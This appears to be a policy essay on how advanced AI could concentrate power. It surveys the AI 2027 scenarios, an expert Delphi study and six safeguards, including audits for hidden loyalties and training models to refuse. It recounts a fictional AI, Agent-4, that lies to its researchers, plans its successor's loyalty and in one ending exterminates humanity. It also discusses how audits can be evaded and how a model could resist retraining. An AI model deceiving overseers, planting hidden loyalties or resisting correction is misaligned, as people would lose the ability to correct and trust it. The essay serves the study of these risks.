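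Hadshar calls the scenario very stylised and does not present it as a forecast. The scenario requires a long series of failures. Foreign intelligence services, investors in other companies and officials who had lost influence would all have strong reasons to look for the bias and several years to do so.

### The two endings of *AI 2027*

*AI 2027* has two endings that diverge at a single decision. OpenBrain, a fictional company that leads American AI development, automates its coding early in 2027. By September, 300,000 copies of a system called Agent-4 are doing its research, thinking about 50 times as fast as humans. The company makes a year's worth of algorithmic progress every week, and its employees can barely follow the research. *AI 2027* compares them to a board of directors, which has formal authority but sees little of the daily work.

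Agent-4 has also developed goals that its makers did not intend. Its training rewarded success at difficult tasks, but could reward honesty only where someone could check it. Agent-4 plans to make its successor loyal to itself. Some tests for deceptive thinking raise alarms, but they are prone to false positives. Researchers then discover that Agent-4 has lied to them about research that might expose it, and the news leaks to the public.

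OpenBrain's leaders and senior defence officials must decide whether to carry on or go back to a less capable model. China is only a few months behind, and the decision-makers would lose much of their own power by slowing down.

In the first ending they carry on, and the government uses OpenBrain's AI throughout the armed forces and builds huge numbers of robots. The AI then kills everyone with a biological weapon. In the second they slow down. The government combines the leading American projects, outside researchers join the work, and OpenBrain adopts a design that lets people follow the AI's reasoning. This allows them to build a superintelligence that obeys its makers, which in practice means a committee of company leaders and government officials. The committee now has power over everyone else. It mostly uses that power well, and the public gets access to the AI and becomes much richer.

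The slowdown therefore saves humanity but still concentrates power. The result mixes the first two outcomes in the table, and it goes well only because the committee is benevolent. When OpenBrain decided whom the new system should obey, an independent authority could have changed the outcome by insisting that the system refuse unlawful orders from the committee. *AI 2027* says in a note that this ending was harder to write because it had to get from a difficult situation to a good result. The committee's good behaviour is therefore poor evidence of how a real committee would behave.

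The leak also matters because if OpenBrain had kept only twenty people, all close to the chief executive, the public might never have learned that there was a decision to make.

Competition could change the decision in either direction. AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026) gives OpenBrain two American rivals that are only a month behind, which the group considers closer to the situation at the start of 2026. Customers and officials could then turn to a rival if they distrusted Agent-4. But OpenBrain could lose its lead if it paused for more than a month, so it would have a stronger reason to dismiss the warnings.

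### What 272 experts expected

Scenarios show how something could happen, but not how likely it is. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Saeri, Graham and colleagues ran a Delphi study, in which experts answer the same questions several times and see one another's anonymous answers between rounds. They surveyed 272 experts from 37 countries in three rounds between September and November 2025, and 214 completed all three. For each risk they knew about, the experts divided 100 points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, according to how likely they thought each level was within five years.

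| Risk | Average severity out of 5 | Chance of catastrophe if nothing changes | Chance with practical, affordable measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous AI capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% | 12% |
| Centralisation of power | 3.47 | 18.0% | 11% |
| Competition between developers or states | 3.49 | 16.6% | 7% |

The 95 per cent confidence interval for the 18 per cent figure runs from 12.1 to 24.8 per cent. Of all the experts asked, 23.5 per cent named the centralisation of power among their top three concerns. Only weapons and cyberattacks ranked higher, at 26.8 per cent.

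The experts thought practical measures would reduce the chance of catastrophe from competition by more than half, but the chance from centralisation by only about two-fifths. One of them explained that the companies building AI are often best placed to benefit from it, which makes their advantage hard to reverse. However, each expert had to imagine the measures, and none was asked which ones would work.

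The 18 per cent figure covers more than dictatorship. A catastrophe could mean more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses or comparable damage to something like democracy, and the category also included the unfair distribution of AI's benefits. This breadth may partly explain why the figure is higher than Tom Davidson's estimate of a 10 per cent chance of AI-enabled coups over 30 years. Saeri and colleagues warn that people who volunteer for such surveys may be unusually worried, and that specialists tend to give extreme outcomes higher probabilities than forecasters with good track records do. The study is stronger evidence that many specialists take the problem seriously than that any of its percentages is right.

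For most risks, the experts considered developers and governments chiefly responsible for prevention. This is awkward for the concentration of power, since developers and governments are also the most likely to gain from it.

### When an early decision matters

A decision made now will have a lasting effect only if the technology does not determine the outcome by itself, the resulting rule survives a change in who holds power, and its supporters still have enough leverage to get it adopted.

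Technology limits the choices available but does not determine which ones people make. Oil wealth led to very different results in Norway, Oman and Equatorial Guinea. Similarly, the design of an AI model does not determine who may give it instructions or who receives the profits.

Making a rule survive a change of leadership is harder. Google promised in 2018 not to develop AI for weapons and dropped the promise in 2025. Hadshar points out that people seeking power could remove safeguards that became inconvenient. A rule lasts longer if someone else can enforce it or if reversing it takes a long time. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* recommends spreading data centres and the essential parts of chip production across several democratic countries. Moving a chip factory takes years, so a new president could not undo this arrangement as quickly as they could drop a promise.

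The people who want such rules may also lose their leverage at different times. AI companies' employees would probably lose theirs first, since the companies most want to automate their work. Rival developers would lose theirs if one company got far ahead. Other workers and taxpayers might keep theirs for much longer, because AI will take longer to spread through the rest of the economy. A rule that only these employees would fight for is therefore more urgent than one that most voters would support.

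The paper argues against waiting for much better AI to advise people on how to share power, because someone could seize control before then with AI of only moderate ability. Whoever did so would also control later systems, so those systems could not restore the balance.

Governments would also have less time to think. The paper describes a scenario in which the century after 1925 happens ten times as fast. The Cuban missile crisis would have lasted 31 hours, and Robert Kennedy believed that his brother's government would have made a much more dangerous decision if it had had only 24 hours. A slowdown would give governments more time. Axios' *First look* (2026) describes a proposal for the United States and China to spread the development of superintelligence over perhaps a decade instead of a single year, partly to prevent power from concentrating.

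Acting early is also risky, because people know less about what they are regulating and a bad rule about AI could last for decades. The last major international agreement on space has stayed in force, practically unchanged, for almost 60 years.

### Whether agreement is easier before anyone knows who will lead

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* argues that some agreements are possible only while nobody knows who will end up with the most power. The United States and China could promise now that whichever builds superintelligence first will respect the other's sovereignty and share the benefits. Each should prefer a guaranteed 20 per cent of the world's future power and resources to a 20 per cent chance of getting everything, but once one of them has won, it has no reason to share.

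Suppose a country values a share s of the future at √s, so a share four times as large is worth only twice as much. If it expects to win everything with probability p and nothing otherwise, it should accept any guaranteed share larger than p².

| What each side thinks its chances are | Smallest shares they would accept | Is a deal possible? |
|---|---|---|
| 50% and 50% | 25% and 25% | Yes |
| 80% and 20% | 64% and 4% | Yes |
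| 99% and 1% | 98% and almost nothing | Yes, but the weaker side gets at most 2% |
| 80% and 80% | 64% and 64% | No |

The argument holds up in part. As the leader becomes surer of winning, the other side can get less from a deal. But a deal doesn't require the two sides to be equally likely to win, and ignorance can prevent one by letting both sides be overconfident, in which case knowing more about each other's progress might help them agree. The model also assumes that having half of the future is worth much more than half the value of having all of it. A government that wanted to dominate for its own sake, or found its rival's survival intolerable, might prefer to gamble.

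Making the winner keep its promise is probably a bigger obstacle. The paper suggests that advanced AI could eventually make promises binding, for example if two countries built automated armies that verifiably could not break a treaty. But this technology might arrive only after it is clear who is ahead.

The historical record is mixed. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed in 1967 that no country could claim the Moon, two years before anyone landed on it. But in 1982 the United States refused to sign the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, largely because of its rules for sharing minerals from the deep seabed, which American companies hoped to mine. Agreement is also possible after the leaders are known. Five countries already had nuclear weapons when the Non-Proliferation Treaty opened for signature in 1968, and the treaty let them keep their weapons while the other members promised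 not to get any.

The paper makes the same argument about power within a country. Nearly all Americans might now support rules to stop a tiny group from taking complete control of the government, but people who later expected to belong to that group would resist them. Many people can already tell whether they might belong to it. The chief executives of three or four frontier developers know that they might, while an accountant in Ohio knows that she won't. The companies know much less about which of them will win, since a leading model usually stays ahead for only about seven weeks. Each therefore still has a selfish reason to support a rule that would restrain the winner.

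### Six decisions

| Decision | Who could make it | Outcome it makes less likely | Adoption by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep enough people with real authority over training and release | Boards, investors, legislatures | Control by a small group in a company, or by AI | No frontier developer is known to have promised a minimum |
| Split that authority | Boards, founders, legislatures | Control by a small group, or a government takeover | Partial, through company boards and trusts |
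| Check models for hidden loyalties | Developers, auditors, large customers | Control by a small group in a company | Research trials and some companies' own tests |
| Train models to refuse to help people seize power | Developers, legislatures, large customers | Control by a small group, or a government takeover | Anthropic explicitly, OpenAI in more general terms |
| Give many people access to strong models | Developers, governments | Dominance by a few firms | Common, except for some dangerous abilities |
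| Share ownership of the gains | Legislatures, developers, shareholders | Dominance by a few firms | Established for oil, but not on a large scale for AI |

### Keeping people with real authority

A rule requiring a minimum number of researchers would be easy to evade, because a company could keep them all and ignore them. A useful rule would count the people who can see and understand what the next model is learning to do, and who can stop it. American regulators similarly set a minimum number of licensed operators for each shift at a nuclear reactor.

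The wages would be affordable. Keeping 500 researchers at $2 million a year each would cost a company $1 billion a year. Anthropic has reportedly committed to buying $895 billion of computing power. If it spread that spending over ten years, the wages would equal about 1 per cent of each year's computing bill.

Waiting for approval would be far more burdensome, because it would slow the research. A company could limit the delay by requiring human approval only for a few decisions, such as what values to give a model, who may instruct it and whether to release it. If a law applied the same minimum to every developer, none of them would fall behind domestic competitors by complying, although they might fall behind foreign ones.

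A staffing rule could also preserve jobs without ensuring scrutiny. American railways employed firemen on diesel locomotives for decades, even though the job of shoveling coal was gone. AI companies could similarly end up with hundreds of people who approve results they do not understand, and their approval might wrongly reassure regulators. An outside auditor could guard against this by occasionally submitting a flawed proposal to see whether anyone rejects it. A large staff also makes theft easier, since a foreign government could bribe any employee with access to a model.

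### Splitting the authority

A company could require several people to approve any major change to a model's training. Suppose a plotter has a 10 per cent chance of corrupting each approver, and each honest approver independently has a 10 per cent chance of wrongly rejecting a harmless proposal.

| Approval needed from | Plotter succeeds | Harmless proposal fails |
|---|---|---|
| One person | 10% | 10% |
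| Any three of five people | 0.9% | 0.9% |
| All five people | 0.001% | 41% |

Requiring three of the five improves both results. Requiring all five gives slightly more protection but causes constant deadlock. In an emergency even a short delay could be dangerous, so it would make sense to let any one of the five halt a system and to require three to restart it.

The protection disappears if one person can dismiss all five, or if the five owe their careers to the same executive. The protection also depends on which part of a decision the company splits. Two officers must act together to launch an American nuclear missile, which protects against a mad officer but not against a mad president, who can give the order alone.

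Anthropic has split some authority by letting a trust, whose members have no financial stake in the company, choose a majority of its board. But the company said in 2023 that a large enough majority of shareholders could change this arrangement without the trustees' consent. The trust is therefore a better check on the chief executive than on the shareholders.

A new body can also become worth capturing. The council in the Apex scenario divided authority among nine people but put all of American AI under their control.

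### Checking for hidden loyalties

Hadshar considers audits of AI systems and better security inside companies among the more promising ways to stop people from secretly training AI to serve them. The two scenarios suggest how such audits could fail. In the Apex story, the auditors' models are too weak to find the bias. In *AI 2027*, the tests raise alarms, but the people in charge can dismiss them as false.

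Developers could reduce the second problem by deciding in advance which results will stop a release and letting someone outside the company enforce this. To address the first, auditors would need models about as good as the one they were checking. An army or a large bank could insist on both measures before buying a system, so customers could act even if no law requires an audit.

Auditors would need computing power and access to the model's parameters and training data, and that access adds to the risk of theft. An audit that found nothing could also do harm, because a ministry that would have used an unchecked model cautiously might trust a certified one completely. Publishing the tests would help other auditors improve them, but it would also let a plotter train a model to pass them. Anyone who learns how to find a hidden loyalty also learns something about how to create one, so governments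 would need to watch the auditors too.

### Teaching models to refuse

People who try to seize power have always needed helpers, who could refuse. AI could replace those helpers, but developers could restore some of the lost protection by training AI to refuse too. Anthropic takes this approach in its constitution, which describes how the company wants Claude to behave. In the January 2026 version, Anthropic asks Claude to think of itself as one of the "many hands" that illegitimate seizures of power have needed, and to refuse to help with them even if Anthropic gives the order. It also asks Claude to judge whether a use of power is legitimate by considering whether the process is fair, whether anyone can hold the people involved to account and whether they are acting openly.

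OpenAI's Model Spec has a similar purpose. In the 2025 version, OpenAI ruled out using its models for mass surveillance or for eroding participation in civic life. This is mainly a promise about what OpenAI will allow. The document is less explicit about what a model should do if OpenAI's own leaders order it to help with these things.

Refusals lose a developer some business, as Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon showed. They are also an incomplete safeguard. Anthropic said in January that its constitution covered its general-access models and that some specialised models did not fully fit it. A plotter could also divide a plan into thousands of innocent-looking tasks and give each to a different copy of the model. A model that refuses may not tell anyone. For now, Anthropic asks Claude to avoid reporting wrongdoing to outsiders without authorisation, because it does not yet trust Claude's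 judgement enough.

The hardest problem is that a company can retrain its models. Anthropic wants Claude to refuse an illegitimate order but not to resist correction. A chief executive with sole control of training could therefore remove the refusal and give the order again. Anthropic could prevent this by building a model that resisted retraining, but if that model turned out to have bad goals, nobody could correct them. Such a model would make the last of the five outcomes more likely. It is safer to keep the model correctable and require several people to approve any change to its refusals.

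A refusal can also be wrong. A model might refuse to help a lawful government put down a violent rebellion, or it might misclassify an ordinary election campaign as a plot. The developer defines legitimacy, so it gains influence over politics even if it has good intentions. Legislatures could reduce this influence by setting the limits themselves, though a government that wanted to abuse its power might then loosen them.

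### Access to strong models

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* recommends giving as many people as possible access to advice from advanced AI, while withholding particular knowledge such as how to make biological weapons. Journalists, judges and opposition parties could then examine a government's claims with tools as good as its own.

Most developers already sell models close to their best, but the delay between internal use and release could come to matter much more. At the pace OpenBrain reaches in *AI 2027*, a three-month delay would leave the public 13 years of algorithmic progress behind. Limiting the gap in ability between internal and public models would therefore protect people better than limiting the number of months between internal use and release.

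Access to AI also does little good if people get it from the companies they need to hold in check, as they do in the Apex scenario. Because rich people and large companies can afford to run far more copies of an AI, governments could pay for computing power for courts, newspapers and universities. These institutions would then depend on the government for it, however.

The main danger of broad access is misuse. One terrible attack using a widely available model could lead voters to put all advanced AI under a single authority, which would concentrate power in the way broad access was meant to prevent. This is a good reason to keep restrictions on the few abilities that could make such an attack possible.

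### Sharing the profits

If a few firms came to dominate the economy, people could still benefit by owning part of them. They could also benefit if the firms gave away some of their profits. *The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe et al., 2020) proposed that AI companies promise in advance to give away part of any very large profits, such as those above 1 per cent of world output. That threshold is now about $1.2 trillion a year, several times what any company has ever earned. The promise costs companies little today because none expects to reach the threshold soon, and they would be much less willing to make it once they expected to.

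No frontier developer is known to have adopted the clause, but OpenAI once had something like it. In 2019 it limited its first investors' returns to 100 times their investment, with any excess going to the non-profit that controlled it. OpenAI removed the limit, which had never taken effect, when it restructured in 2025, and the non-profit received about 26 per cent of the shares instead.

Governments could instead acquire shares in AI companies through a public wealth fund, by purchase or taxation. The stake would have to be very large to replace people's wages. If AI companies made $2 trillion a year and a fund owned 10 per cent of them, it would receive $200 billion, or about $590 a year for each American. A much bigger stake would give private investors less reason to fund new data centres and give the government a financial interest in the companies' dominance. A finance minister who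 relied on the dividends might be reluctant to break up a monopoly or fine it for taking risks.

Citizens would also depend on whoever controlled the payments. Alaska has put part of its oil revenue into a fund since the 1970s and paid residents a yearly dividend since 1982. The state's constitution protects the fund's capital, but only ordinary law set the dividend. In 2016 the governor cut it by about half, and the state's highest court upheld the decision. Alaskans could vote him out, and he still needed the economy that their work supported. People who lived entirely on dividends from AI would want the payments themselves written into the constitution, and they would have a better chance of achieving this while they still had jobs.
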